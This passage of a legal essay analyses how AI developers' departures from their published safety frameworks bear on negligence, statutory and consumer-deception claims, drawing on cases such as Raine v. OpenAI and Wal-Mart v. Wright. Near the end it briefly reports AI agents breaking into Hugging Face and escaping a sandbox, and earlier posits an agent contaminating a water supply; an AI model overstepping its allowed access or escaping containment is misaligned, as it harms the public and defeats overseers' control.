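The answer changes at a probability of 1 in 50,000, where the expected loss is $2 million. Honest experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten and fall on opposite sides of that threshold, so the framework might decide the question. If the developer knew the approximate cost and the size of the possible loss, and adopted the safeguard only for safety, it must have thought the probability was higher than 1 in 50,000. The jury could treat that as an estimate from the best-informed party, made before a lawsuit could influence it. If the developer adopted the safeguard mainly to reassure investors, the jury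 couldn't infer that estimate from its decision.

The parties could also dispute the burden. Suppose installing the safeguard would have delayed a release and cost the developer another $10 million in profit. The total burden is then $12 million, and skipping the safeguard looks reasonable even at a probability of 1 in 10,000. The families could reply that most of this profit would have arrived a few weeks later, or that customers would have bought a similar product from someone else, so the real cost to society was much smaller. A framework helps with that dispute only if the developer considered delay when it wrote the rule. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in a sense, because promising to pause development means accepting delay.

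Even if an omission was clearly unreasonable, the families must also prove that it caused the disaster. Suppose the model carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster from all causes, and the missing safeguard would have lowered that chance by 1 in 10,000, or a tenth. If a disaster happened and nobody could tell how, there would be only a 10% chance that the omission caused it, and civil courts usually require more than 50%. The families would need evidence of how the disaster happened.

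### When a public promise creates a duty

None of this helps a plaintiff to whom the developer owed no duty. A private manual rarely creates a duty, and the Florida decisions that Marshall Dennehey collects include rulings to that effect. A published framework differs in an important way because outsiders can read it and rely on it.

Sections 323 and 324A of the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts* cover people who take on a protective task that they might have been free to refuse. Section 323 protects the person they agreed to help, and section 324A protects third parties. Under both, the plaintiff must show that the defendant undertook services it should have recognised as necessary for someone's protection, and that its lack of reasonable care led to physical harm. The plaintiff must also show that the carelessness increased the risk or that the harm resulted from someone's reliance on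 the undertaking. Under section 324A, the plaintiff can instead show that the defendant had taken over a duty that someone else owed to the victim.

A water company might let an AI agent operate some of its pumps and drop its usual monitoring because the developer has promised in its framework to watch for dangerous actions and stop them. The developer then lets its own monitoring lapse, and the agent contaminates the supply. A customer who falls ill has probably never heard of the framework, but under section 324A the water company's reliance can be enough.

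The case is much weaker for a stranger who dies in an epidemic started with a model's help, because the stranger did not rely on the framework and probably nobody responsible for protecting the stranger did either. A lawyer could argue that the government held back from regulating because of the developer's promises, but it would be very hard to prove that one particular promise made the difference.

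The increased-risk route would also be hard to use. Courts generally compare the danger with what it would have been if the defendant had never offered to help. Skipping a promised test leaves the public facing the same model it would have faced without the promise. Releasing the model may well have increased the danger, but that supports an ordinary duty of care, and the framework adds little to that argument. Courts also disagree about whether a promise alone is enough or the defendant must have begun to carry it out.

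A plaintiff who overcomes these obstacles establishes only that the developer had a duty to perform the task with *reasonable care*, which is less than a duty to keep every promise in the framework exactly as written. A developer that replaced its promised monitoring with something equally good would depart from the framework without breaching this duty, unless the change itself harmed someone who was relying on the original monitoring.

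### Could SB 53 give a private plaintiff more than evidence?

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, codified in section 669 of California's Evidence Code, someone who violates a safety statute is presumed to have been negligent. A departure can violate SB 53, so a plaintiff could try to invoke this presumption if the injury was of the kind the statute was meant to prevent. The presumption would spare the plaintiff much of the argument about reasonableness.

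Only the Attorney General may seek penalties under SB 53, but that does not prevent a plaintiff from relying on section 669. The section changes what she has to prove in a negligence case she could have brought anyway, without creating a new right to sue.

The kind of injury is a more serious obstacle. SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes, so someone hurt in an AI-assisted attack with two hundred victims would have suffered the kind of harm it is meant to prevent, but the parents of one teenager who died after talking to a chatbot would not. An attack that killed three people but could have killed thousands falls in between, and either side could make a reasonable argument.

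The greatest difficulty is that SB 53 does not specify which precautions developers must take. In *Alber v. Owens* (1967), the Supreme Court of California applied negligence per se to construction safety orders that required employers to put railings on the open sides of scaffolds ten feet or more above the ground. Public officials had chosen both the precaution and the height. Plaintiff Magazine's *The right way, or the lazy way* quotes a 2013 California decision under which the presumption of negligence applies where the court "has adopted the conduct prescribed by statute" as the standard of care. A court that adopted SB 53's duty to comply with a published framework would have to adopt a separate standard for each company, and the company that had promised the most would face the strictest one.

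A plaintiff can answer that the legislature chose to let each developer write its own rules. A court would probably still refuse the presumption and let the jury weigh the violation along with the other evidence, though no rule requires that.

Even if the court allowed the presumption, the developer could rebut it more easily than it could defend itself against the Attorney General. Section 15 of the *Restatement (Third) Torts* (2010) excuses a violation if the defendant took reasonable care in trying to comply, and California's test is similar. A company that missed a promised test because of a mix-up between two teams could therefore rebut the presumption by showing that its procedures were sound and that such mix-ups happen in careful firms, but a company that skipped the test deliberately could not.

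California's lawmakers could settle the question, and they have intervened in a similar one before. Until 1971, injured people routinely used the state's workplace safety rules to prove negligence, according to FindLaw's *Increased Liability To Third Parties From Cal-OSHA Violations*. The legislature then limited the rules to cases between employees and their own employers, but later allowed their use in third-party cases again. SB 53 has no clause that limits or allows such use in negligence cases.

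### How *Raine v. OpenAI* uses the company's safety process

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), they allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his suicide. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair business practices, among others.

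Their claim of a departure concerns GPT-4o, the model Adam used. They allege that Altman moved its launch to 13 May 2024 to beat a Google event by a day, that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time to look for ways the model could cause harm. They accuse unnamed employees of helping to bypass the company's "established safety testing protocols". They also say the Preparedness Framework required highly qualified experts and outside auditors to evaluate high-risk systems extensively.

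This allegation of a departure is weaker than it first appears. In that passage the Raines name no clause that set a minimum period for testing, and they do not say that GPT-4o counted as a high-risk system. They describe the team that applied the framework as evaluating *catastrophic* risks. Another month of testing for biological weapons would probably have revealed nothing about how the model responds to a suicidal teenager. OpenAI could therefore argue that the framework is irrelevant to Adam's death, or that any departure from it shows at most that the company was generally in a hurry.

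A comparison of two test methods may help the Raines more, though it involves no broken promise. They cite OpenAI's later results for GPT-4o on requests for self-harm instructions. The model scored 100% when tested with single prompts, but 73.5% when tested over several turns of conversation. The Raines infer that OpenAI relied almost entirely on single prompts before the release. If they can prove that, they can point to a feasible test that was directly relevant to how Adam used the product, with reason to think it would have exposed the problem.

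The Raines also rely on changes to OpenAI's instructions for the model's behaviour. In guidelines from 2022, OpenAI told the model to refuse content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm. The Raines read this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, which seems broader than the wording. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced the guidelines with its Model Spec, where it told the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when a user raised mental health, but still not to encourage or enable self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that these instructions contradicted each other. In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a heading about taking extra care.

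These were amendments, so following the new instructions was not a departure from the old ones. But the old rule is still evidence that a stricter approach was feasible, and the Raines point out that OpenAI kept using flat refusals for copyrighted material. OpenAI might answer that refusing to talk to a suicidal person can also do harm, in which case the older rule was not obviously more careful.

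In their negligence claims, the Raines argue that a reasonable company would have tested more thoroughly, stopped conversations about suicide, and added age checks and parental controls. They do not treat a departure from the framework as the breach itself, but the alleged shortcuts make the carelessness easier to believe. The shortcuts may matter even more to the claim for punitive damages, for which the family must prove something worse than carelessness, such as conscious disregard for safety. That is easier to prove if an executive received a specific warning and overruled it.

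Other families have repeated the account of compressed testing, for example in the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). This adds little evidence, because both complaints quote the same employee saying that OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). Four of the eight cases described in the motion for coordination include claims of negligence per se, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). *Raine* has no such claim, and SB 53 could not have supported one because it took effect after Adam's death.

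By 1 December the group had grown to 33 pending suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would take it outside product liability law. If OpenAI wins that argument, the families will depend more on negligence, and evidence about how the company tested its model will matter more. Eight state attorneys general have brought separate suits (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

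### Before anyone is hurt

The Raines can sue for negligence because their son died. If a developer skips every test in its framework and no one is harmed, nobody has a negligence claim for damages.

A regulator or director can still treat a departure as a clue to how the company behaves when outsiders are not looking, but the clue is weaker if careful companies often depart from their frameworks too. Suppose a regulator thinks that one developer in five is careless, that careless developers skip a given promised test 40% of the time, and that careful ones skip it 10% of the time. After one unexplained departure, the chance that this developer is careless rises from 20% to 50%. If the promises are so ambitious that careful developers miss them 30% of the time, it rises only to 25%. A good explanation would lower either figure, so the regulator should ask for one before drawing a conclusion.

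An early inquiry also produces better evidence for any later trial. After a disaster, witnesses remember having had doubts, and jurors struggle to believe that the danger ever looked small. A dated memo in which an engineer objects to a missing test and a manager gives reasons for going ahead records what they knew and how they weighed it at the time. The memo could protect a developer that had good reasons and make punitive damages more likely for one that had none. A director who reads it before any disaster can also order the test.

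## The view that a developer's own rules are the wrong measure of care

Suppose a driver resolves never to go above 40 miles per hour on a road where 55 is safe, and then drives at 45. She has broken her own rule, but she hasn't been careless. On the third view, courts should treat an AI developer that departs from its framework the same way. The developer may have promised more than reasonable care, and if its conduct was still reasonable, its victims have no better claim against it than against a rival that never promised anything.

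Courts have taken this argument seriously for more than a century. Some let the jury hear about the broken rule but require a warning that the rule is not the legal standard. Others exclude a rule from evidence if it demanded more than reasonable care.

### A puddle at Wal-Mart

Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle in the outdoor garden section of an Indiana Wal-Mart. The store's manual required employees to cordon off spills, put out safety cones and never leave spills unattended. Witnesses disagreed about whether those rules applied outdoors, where rain and plant watering regularly left puddles. The jury put Wright's damages at $600,000, which was reduced to $420,000 because she was 30% at fault.

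In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002), the Indiana Supreme Court threw out the verdict because of one paragraph in the jury instructions. The trial judge had told jurors that violations of Wal-Mart's manual tended to show "the degree of care recognized by Wal-Mart as ordinary care", meaning reasonable care. The court found two mistakes in this. First, Wal-Mart might have written its rules for reasons unrelated to safety, such as making the store look clean or protecting merchandise, so they did not necessarily show what it thought ordinary care required. Second, Wal-Mart's opinion of what ordinary care required was irrelevant. A company's sincere belief that it is being careful does not excuse conduct that falls short, and the court held that a company's belief that it should do better than reasonable care is just as irrelevant.

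The best argument for the third view is that it treats both sides alike. If OpenAI could not escape liability by proving that it followed its Preparedness Framework, it seems unfair to let a plaintiff win by proving that OpenAI departed from it.

But a safety rule can reflect a company's opinion about how dangerous something is, as well as its opinion about how much care the law demands. The company's opinion about the law is irrelevant, but it may know more than anyone about the danger. An AI developer has special knowledge of its models, whereas Wal-Mart had no special knowledge of puddles, so the court lost little by ignoring its opinion of how dangerous they were.

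The court ordered a new trial but did not rule the manual inadmissible, which Wal-Mart had never argued. It ordered the new trial because the rest of the instructions had not corrected the faulty paragraph and Wright's lawyer had based much of the case on the manual. During jury selection, for example, a potential juror agreed that if she ignored her own employer's procedures, she would fall below what the company thought reasonable. People very easily assume that someone who broke a rule was careless, and they would probably assume it even more readily if the rule came from a document about preventing catastrophes.

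### A flashlight at the opera

New York's highest court went further in a case about a fall at the Metropolitan Opera. In December 2001 Donald Taitt, who had Parkinson's disease and walked unsteadily, returned late from an intermission, after the lights had gone down. When Estelle Gilson stepped into the aisle to let him and his wife reach their seats, he lost his balance and fell onto her, and she fell down four steps into the balcony railing. Under the opera's staff rules, ushers should have escorted ticket holders with flashlights when the lights were low, but nobody had escorted the Taitts.

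In *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera* (2005), the New York Court of Appeals voted six to one to end the case without a trial. The majority held that a theatre must keep its premises reasonably safe but need not escort infirm patrons to their seats. The flashlight rule therefore went beyond ordinary care, and breaking it could not count even as evidence of negligence. The dissenting judge, G.B. Smith, would have let a jury decide whether the ushers acted reasonably when they let Taitt walk in unaided. He thought the rule showed that the opera recognised the importance of a flashlight. He also relied on an expert who had measured very low light in the aisles, although the opera objected that the expert had tested the wrong aisle.

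The majority's approach is circular in hard cases. A judge must decide what reasonable care requires before deciding whether the internal rule requires more. The jury hardly needs the rule if the judge already knows that, and a judge who does not know cannot tell whether the rule goes too far. This did not matter much in *Gilson*, because judges can draw on ordinary experience of audiences finding their seats in the dark. They have no such experience of how long a reasonable developer would test a model for its ability to help make a pathogen.

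In *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera*, the lower court, the New York Appellate Division, had also left open a claim by a plaintiff who relied on the rule and was harmed as a result. Few operagoers read the ushers' handbook, but a business that relied on an AI developer's published framework might have such a claim.

### What later courts have done

New York courts have continued to follow *Gilson*. In *Pomahac v TrizecHahn 1065 Ave. of Ams., LLC*, a building's owners usually put down a certain number of mats in wet weather but had not done so on the day of an accident. The court accepted that breaking an internal policy can be some evidence of negligence, but not where the policy demands more than reasonable care, and found that the missing mats did not justify a trial. In 2016 another New York appeals court ordered a new trial on liability because the jury had seen internal rules, apparently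 for running a subway train, that were stricter than the common law (New York Appellate Digest's *Allowing in Evidence Internal Rules Which Imposed a Higher Standard of Care* (2016)).

An AI developer sued in New York could ask for the same treatment. But once the RAISE Act takes effect, a plaintiff could argue that a framework is no longer merely an internal rule, though the state still does not choose its contents.

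*Discount Tire v. Bradford*, a 2023 Florida case that two defence lawyers describe in a Bloomberg Law article, shows how harsh the third view can be. A customer bought two new tires, and the shop moved his 14-year-old rear tires to the front, despite a company policy against servicing tires more than ten years old. Four months later the left front tire came apart, and the customer and his son died in the crash. The plaintiff's own expert called the policy "above and beyond" what other retailers did. A trial witness could name only one other business with such a policy, his own single shop. The appeals court held that the industry's standard of care controlled, not the company's policy.

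The shop ignored the policy, which addressed exactly the danger that killed two people. Still, the court could compare Discount Tire with a large, established trade in which most companies had no such rule. To show that the whole trade was careless about old tires, the plaintiff needed more evidence than the policy of one unusually strict company.

The Michigan Supreme Court adopted a compromise in *Meyers v Rieck* (2022). Samuel Corrado, a nursing-home resident with a feeding tube, vomited twice in about an hour and a half. A standing order at the home required staff to report a second episode to a doctor immediately. The nurse waited 20 to 30 minutes before calling, could not reach the doctor, told a supervisor and went on a break. Corrado died after inhaling fluid. A lower court had ruled that the jury could not see the standing order at all.

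The Supreme Court, citing *Wright* among other cases, agreed that breaking the order was not in itself malpractice. But it rejected a blanket ban on such evidence. The order reflected medical judgment about how to treat a patient like Corrado, so the court thought it could be relevant to how to treat him. Future juries may see such an order if it is relevant and the judge tells them that it does not set the standard of care. For AI, this seems better than New York's approach because the judge can decide what the jury may see without first knowing what reasonable care requires.

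### The comparison with later repairs

If a shop installs a handrail the day after a customer falls down its stairs, the customer generally cannot use the new handrail to prove that the shop was negligent. *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2010), in the Federal Rules of Evidence, establishes this for US federal courts, and California has a comparable rule. The committee that drafted the federal rule reasoned that a repair is not an admission of fault, because careful people also learn from accidents, and, more importantly, that courts should not discourage people from making things safer. It expected Rule 407 to cover changes in company rules as well as physical repairs.

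If a developer adds a test to its framework after a disaster, the victims cannot use that addition to prove that the developer was careless for not running the test earlier. A supporter of the third view would also argue that it seems perverse to protect a company that adopts a strict rule only after someone dies while penalising one that adopted the same rule before anyone was hurt.

The parallel fails partly because the federal rule covers only measures a company takes after the harm, as the committee made explicit in 1997. That limit makes sense, since a rule written afterwards may reflect only hindsight, while one written beforehand shows what the company knew in time to act on it. More fundamentally, the shop in the usual case installed the handrail, whereas a developer that departs from its framework has promised a precaution and not taken it. Excluding the evidence would be like protecting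 a shop that put up a sign about a handrail and never fitted one.

Even for true repairs, the exclusion has limits. If the shop claims that a handrail was impossible, the customer can use the new one as evidence that it was possible. The exclusion also does not apply if a second customer falls after the shop has adopted a handrail rule, because the rule came before the second injury. Similarly, a developer that strengthened its framework after one disaster and then ignored the new rule could not use the exclusion to keep that rule out of evidence when victims of the next disaster sued.

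### A better safeguard and a pointless step

A developer might promise in its framework to use a filter that blocks 90% of test requests for help with making pathogens, then replace it shortly before a release with one that blocks 98% of the same requests. The developer would have departed from its framework, and it may have violated SB 53 unless it changes the document, but it would be absurd to call the replacement careless. The third view easily gives the right answer here.

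Real substitutions are less clear-cut. In 2024, Anthropic finished its evaluations three days late in return for better tests, and Anthropic itself judged the trade worthwhile. In the filter example, the new filter might be easier to trick with requests that the engineers never tried. The developer would need to show that it had compared the new filter with the original safeguard before the release, on more than one kind of attack. A jury cannot judge that comparison without knowing what the original safeguard was, so a developer with a good reason for a departure may want the framework in evidence.

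The case is easier when the skipped step was pointless. Suppose the framework requires a multiple-choice biology exam before each release, and every recent model, dangerous or not, gets nearly full marks. A developer that skips the exam loses no useful information. A negligence claim based on the omission would fail even under the second view, since the exam could not have prevented any harm. The third view adds only that the jury should not hear about the omission, because it might mislead them. Companies do have rules that were never about safety, as the Indiana court pointed out. The lower court in *Gilson* suspected that the opera's ban on seating latecomers was a matter of etiquette.

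But a useful step can look pointless for years. If nineteen models pass a test, the team running it will be tempted to skip it for the twentieth, even though that model may be the first capable of failing.

### Following a framework that is too weak

Under the third view, a developer that did everything it promised may still have failed to take proper care. In *Meyers*, the Michigan judges imagined a standing order that told nurses to wait a day after the second episode of vomiting. They would have been reluctant to accept that a nurse who followed "such a slack order" had taken proper care. Matching the rest of an industry doesn't guarantee proper care either. The judges repeated Learned Hand's 1932 remark that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

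Outside assessments suggest that this problem exists in AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, measures them against defined limits and reduces them, and who inside the company has the authority to object. Vague wording such as "may consider" earned less than a firm commitment. The median score was 18%, and the lowest was Cohere's 8%. No company scored above 10% for committing to look for kinds of risk it had not already listed. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

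The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asks independent experts to grade companies from A to F. In July 2026, the highest grade its panel gave for safety frameworks was a B- (*AI Safety Index*, 2026). Five of the nine companies it graded had published a framework.

| Developer | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
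|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two assessments largely agree, but they are not independent, because the institute took its indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues did their work. The assessments also cover different versions of some companies' policies. Anthropic's 2025 score, for instance, is for a policy the company replaced in February 2026.

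Some of the specific criticisms are more informative than the grades. The 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found that Meta had set the trigger for its safeguards too high, and that xAI had numerical thresholds but did not specify what it would do when a model crossed one. The 2026 panel still considered xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding. A company whose framework specifies no response could measure a dangerous ability, record that the model had crossed the threshold, release it anyway and still comply with its framework.

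Neither assessment proves that any developer was negligent. Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational. They scored documents, so a company that does more than it writes down would score lower than its practices deserve. A company could also score well for having a threshold that is too high to catch anything. But the results do undermine the third view's assumption that a developer's rules usually demand more than reasonable care. A single rule in a weak framework may still be stricter than the law requires, but a developer should have to show that.

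### When there is no outside standard to apply

The third view works well when a court can find a standard outside the company's own rules. In *Discount Tire*, the court could look at what other tire shops did. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, and their practices are new and unstable. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR surveyed in 2025 included conditions for halting deployment, which might have become an industry custom. By July 2026, however, the institute's reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put a durable alternative in place. If reasonable care meant whatever the leading companies were doing, the legal standard would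 have dropped when they weakened their pledges.

The gap is wider in some areas than in others. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. It would score 75% on governance, where companies can borrow much of what they need, such as internal audits and board risk committees, from banks and nuclear operators. It would score only 39% on analysing and measuring risk, where the researchers suggest that mature methods may not exist yet. A court could therefore judge a missing audit by the practice of other industries without paying much attention to the framework. But if a developer skipped a test for dangerous abilities, its own rule might be the best available evidence of what a careful company would have done.

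Even the best available evidence can be poor, since the developer may have guessed at a number because it had to write something down. Michigan's approach would at least let a jury see the rule, with a warning, and hear experts argue whether the precaution was worth taking. Those experts may be hard to find, since many of the people who know these models best work for the companies that build them.

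## The view that a departure is a broken promise to the public

On the fourth view, a developer that tells the public it runs a test and then does not run it has wronged people by misleading them, whether or not the test was useful or any rival ran it. Similarly, a butcher who sells ordinary beef as organic has cheated his customers even if the beef is good. A plaintiff suing over the broken promise would therefore not need an expert to testify about how much testing a careful developer would have done.

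On this view, the court asks how a reasonable reader would have understood the promise, and it does not have to decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

A developer can therefore avoid this wrong by disclosing the departure. If it announces before a release that it has dropped a test, it may be careless and may be violating SB 53, but it has not deceived anyone who saw the announcement. The main weakness of this view as a way of policing catastrophic risk is that disclosure lets customers take their business elsewhere but gives no such choice to a stranger who might die in an epidemic.

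### Broken privacy promises

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, defined deception in a 1983 policy statement. A company must have said, omitted or done something likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. The point must also be *material*, meaning likely to affect what those consumers choose or do. The FTC presumes that a company's express claims are material. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive, that any particular customer believed the claim, or that anyone was harmed.

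Privacy policies are the closest precedent for safety frameworks. Congress has never passed a general privacy law for businesses, but companies published privacy policies anyway, and the FTC began to treat departures from them as deception.

Snapchat told users that the photos and videos they sent would disappear forever after a few seconds. According to the FTC, recipients could keep them by several simple methods, such as opening them in another company's app. The FTC also alleged that Snapchat transmitted the location of some Android users, although its privacy policy said it did not. Snapchat settled in 2014 without paying a fine, but it had to stop misrepresenting its practices and run a privacy programme, with outside assessments, for twenty years.

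Facebook's case includes something very like a skipped safety test. Facebook gave some outside apps a "Verified" badge and told users it had taken extra steps to check the apps' security. In 2011 the FTC alleged that Facebook had done no more to check those apps than any others. It also accused the company of letting apps see information that users had restricted to their friends. Facebook settled on terms much like Snapchat's. In 2019 the FTC accused it of violating that settlement, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year.

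The FTC did not have to show that either company protected privacy less well than its competitors. But both companies settled, so no court decided whether the original accusations were true.

If an AI developer published "outside experts test every new model for biological risk" and then released a model without the test, it would be in much the same position as Facebook with its badges. The first case would probably cost it little, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first act of deception. The settlement would matter more than the money, because it would turn a promise the developer could drop at will into an order that could be very expensive to break. But private citizens cannot sue under section 5, so all of this depends on whether the commissioners choose to bring the case.

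### California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law lets more people sue. It prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and each of those words supports a separate kind of claim. A practice is "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive members of the public. Unlike ordinary fraud, this doesn't require proof that the speaker knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. A practice is "unlawful" if it violates almost any other law, and lawyers say that such a claim *borrows* the other law.

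The Attorney General, district attorneys and some city attorneys can sue for an order to stop the practice, restitution of money that people lost, and a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice and can get only an order and restitution. For claims of deception, the Supreme Court of California has also required the private plaintiff to have relied on the misleading statement.

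Courts may count each misleading communication as a separate violation, and 400 violations at $2,500 each would equal SB 53's $1 million penalty. Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million under California's unfair competition and false advertising laws for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The courts counted more than 240,000 violations and set the penalty at $1,250 for each. If a developer repeated a false claim about its testing in thousands of sales emails, a deception suit could cost it far more than a suit over the missing test.

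A developer could object that a safety framework is a contribution to public debate, not an advertisement, and that the First Amendment protects it. Nike made that argument about its statements on factory conditions. In the 1990s, critics accused Nike's Asian suppliers of underpaying and mistreating workers. Nike responded in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued Nike under the state's Unfair Competition Law, alleging that its responses were false.

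In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the Supreme Court of California decided by four votes to three that Nike's statements were commercial speech, which a state may punish if it is false or misleading. The majority reached this conclusion because Nike was a business, its audience included likely customers, and it was making factual claims about its own operations. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but then dismissed it without deciding the case. Nike settled in 2003 by paying $1.5 million to a labour-monitoring group, so nobody proved that its statements were false.

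By the same reasoning, a developer's claim that it tested a model would be commercial speech even in a long policy document that policymakers also read. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry would probably not be commercial speech, because they are opinions.

Kasky could not bring that suit today. He claimed no loss of his own, and in 2004 California's voters began requiring private plaintiffs to have lost money or property.

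### Can a private plaintiff borrow SB 53?

Suppose a hospital buys access to a model because the developer's statutory framework promises outside tests, and the developer then skips them. Only the Attorney General can sue for the SB 53 penalty, but the hospital might try to use the violation as the "unlawful" practice in its own suit.

The hospital has a good argument. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the Supreme Court of California let bank customers borrow a federal savings law even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under that law directly. A plaintiff generally cannot borrow a law if the legislature has actually barred such claims or clearly permitted the conduct. California's legislature wrote such a bar into the state's consumer privacy act, which provides that nothing in it may serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law. SB 53 has no such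 provision. It lets only the Attorney General sue for its penalty, but the hospital would be seeking its money back, not that penalty.

The developer would answer that legislators who named a single enforcer did not want every customer to sue over the details of a framework. That is a fair guess, but the legislators didn't write it down.

Even if the court let the hospital borrow SB 53, the hospital would still have to show that it lost money because of the violation. It could show this if it paid for a tested model and got an untested one. Someone who uses the free version of a chatbot would find this much harder.

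### Florida and eight other states

State attorneys general have already brought deception claims against OpenAI. Of these suits, Florida's most clearly alleges a departure from a published framework, though only in passing.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of deceptive and unfair practices, negligence and creating a public nuisance. It repeats the allegations in *Raine v. OpenAI* about rushed tests of GPT-4o and about the Preparedness Framework's requirements for high-risk systems. The obvious reply is that OpenAI rated GPT-4o's overall risk as medium in its August 2024 safety report.

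Florida defines a deceptive act much as the FTC does, but Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier does not include the framework in his list of statements he calls deceptive. The nearest item is "Falsely representing that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing". To decide whether testing was "adequate", a court would have to decide how much testing was enough, which is the question this theory was supposed to avoid. Uthmeier would have a cleaner claim if he quoted OpenAI's description of a particular test and showed that the company never ran it.

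Elsewhere in its complaint, Florida cites a promise that is easier to check. OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Florida alleges that the team got 1% to 2%, mostly on the oldest machines with the worst chips. A court could compare those numbers without deciding how much safety research a careful company does.

Any claim that OpenAI broke its 20% pledge would have to specify the total that the percentage applied to. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be used over four years. OpenAI's total computing power grew quickly afterwards, so a small share of the later total could be a larger share of the promised amount. But OpenAI dissolved the team in less than a year, which makes it hard to argue that the team was still going to receive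 the rest. The pledge was never part of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI first published five months after making the pledge.

Carelessness also matters when Florida seeks penalties. The state can collect up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was deceptive. A company could therefore be penalised for an honest mistake that a careful company would have caught.

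On 14 October eight more states filed separate suits: Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks, such as reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. Some also want the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI shows that they are aligned with human values. OpenAI answered that it had built protections suited to users' ages, including parental controls and break reminders.

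As the attorneys general described them, these suits mainly concern a consumer product and what OpenAI told people about it, and a state could win one without mentioning the Preparedness Framework. Campbell (2026) reported in *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* that the suits also cover OpenAI's recent trouble with rogue agents.

Five of the eight states had signed a letter to OpenAI in August about its models' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. The letter warned that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection laws and asked it to preserve its records (State attorneys general, 2026). According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, fifteen states signed the letter, and they told OpenAI to stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show that it could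 do it safely. The request for records may turn out to be the most useful part, because a state that wants to prove that OpenAI's public statements did not match its conduct will need to know what the company's staff were doing at the time.

### Four nonprofits against five developers

On 12 November four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law alone. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies are building systems they do not understand or control, have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm, and must be stopped.

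The nonprofits open by quoting the companies' own warnings, such as the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". They write that the defendants "have been frank" about the danger. A company that has been frank about a danger has not deceived anyone about it, so this opening argument fits the "unlawful" and "unfair" parts of the statute better than the "fraudulent" part. It would apply equally to a developer that had kept every promise in its framework.

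They must also show that they lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the Supreme Court of California held that an organisation can meet that requirement if it diverted staff time to counter a business practice and was not simply preparing to sue. A group that already campaigned on AI would need to show what it did differently because of these companies.

### California's agreement with OpenAI and the suit that followed

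OpenAI also made promises to California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that the company needed his cooperation to restructure as a for-profit business, and that it completed the change in October 2025, tied to an agreement with him. In the agreement, OpenAI promised that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent would keep the power to halt a model's release, and that directors of the for-profit company would put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns when they decided safety questions.

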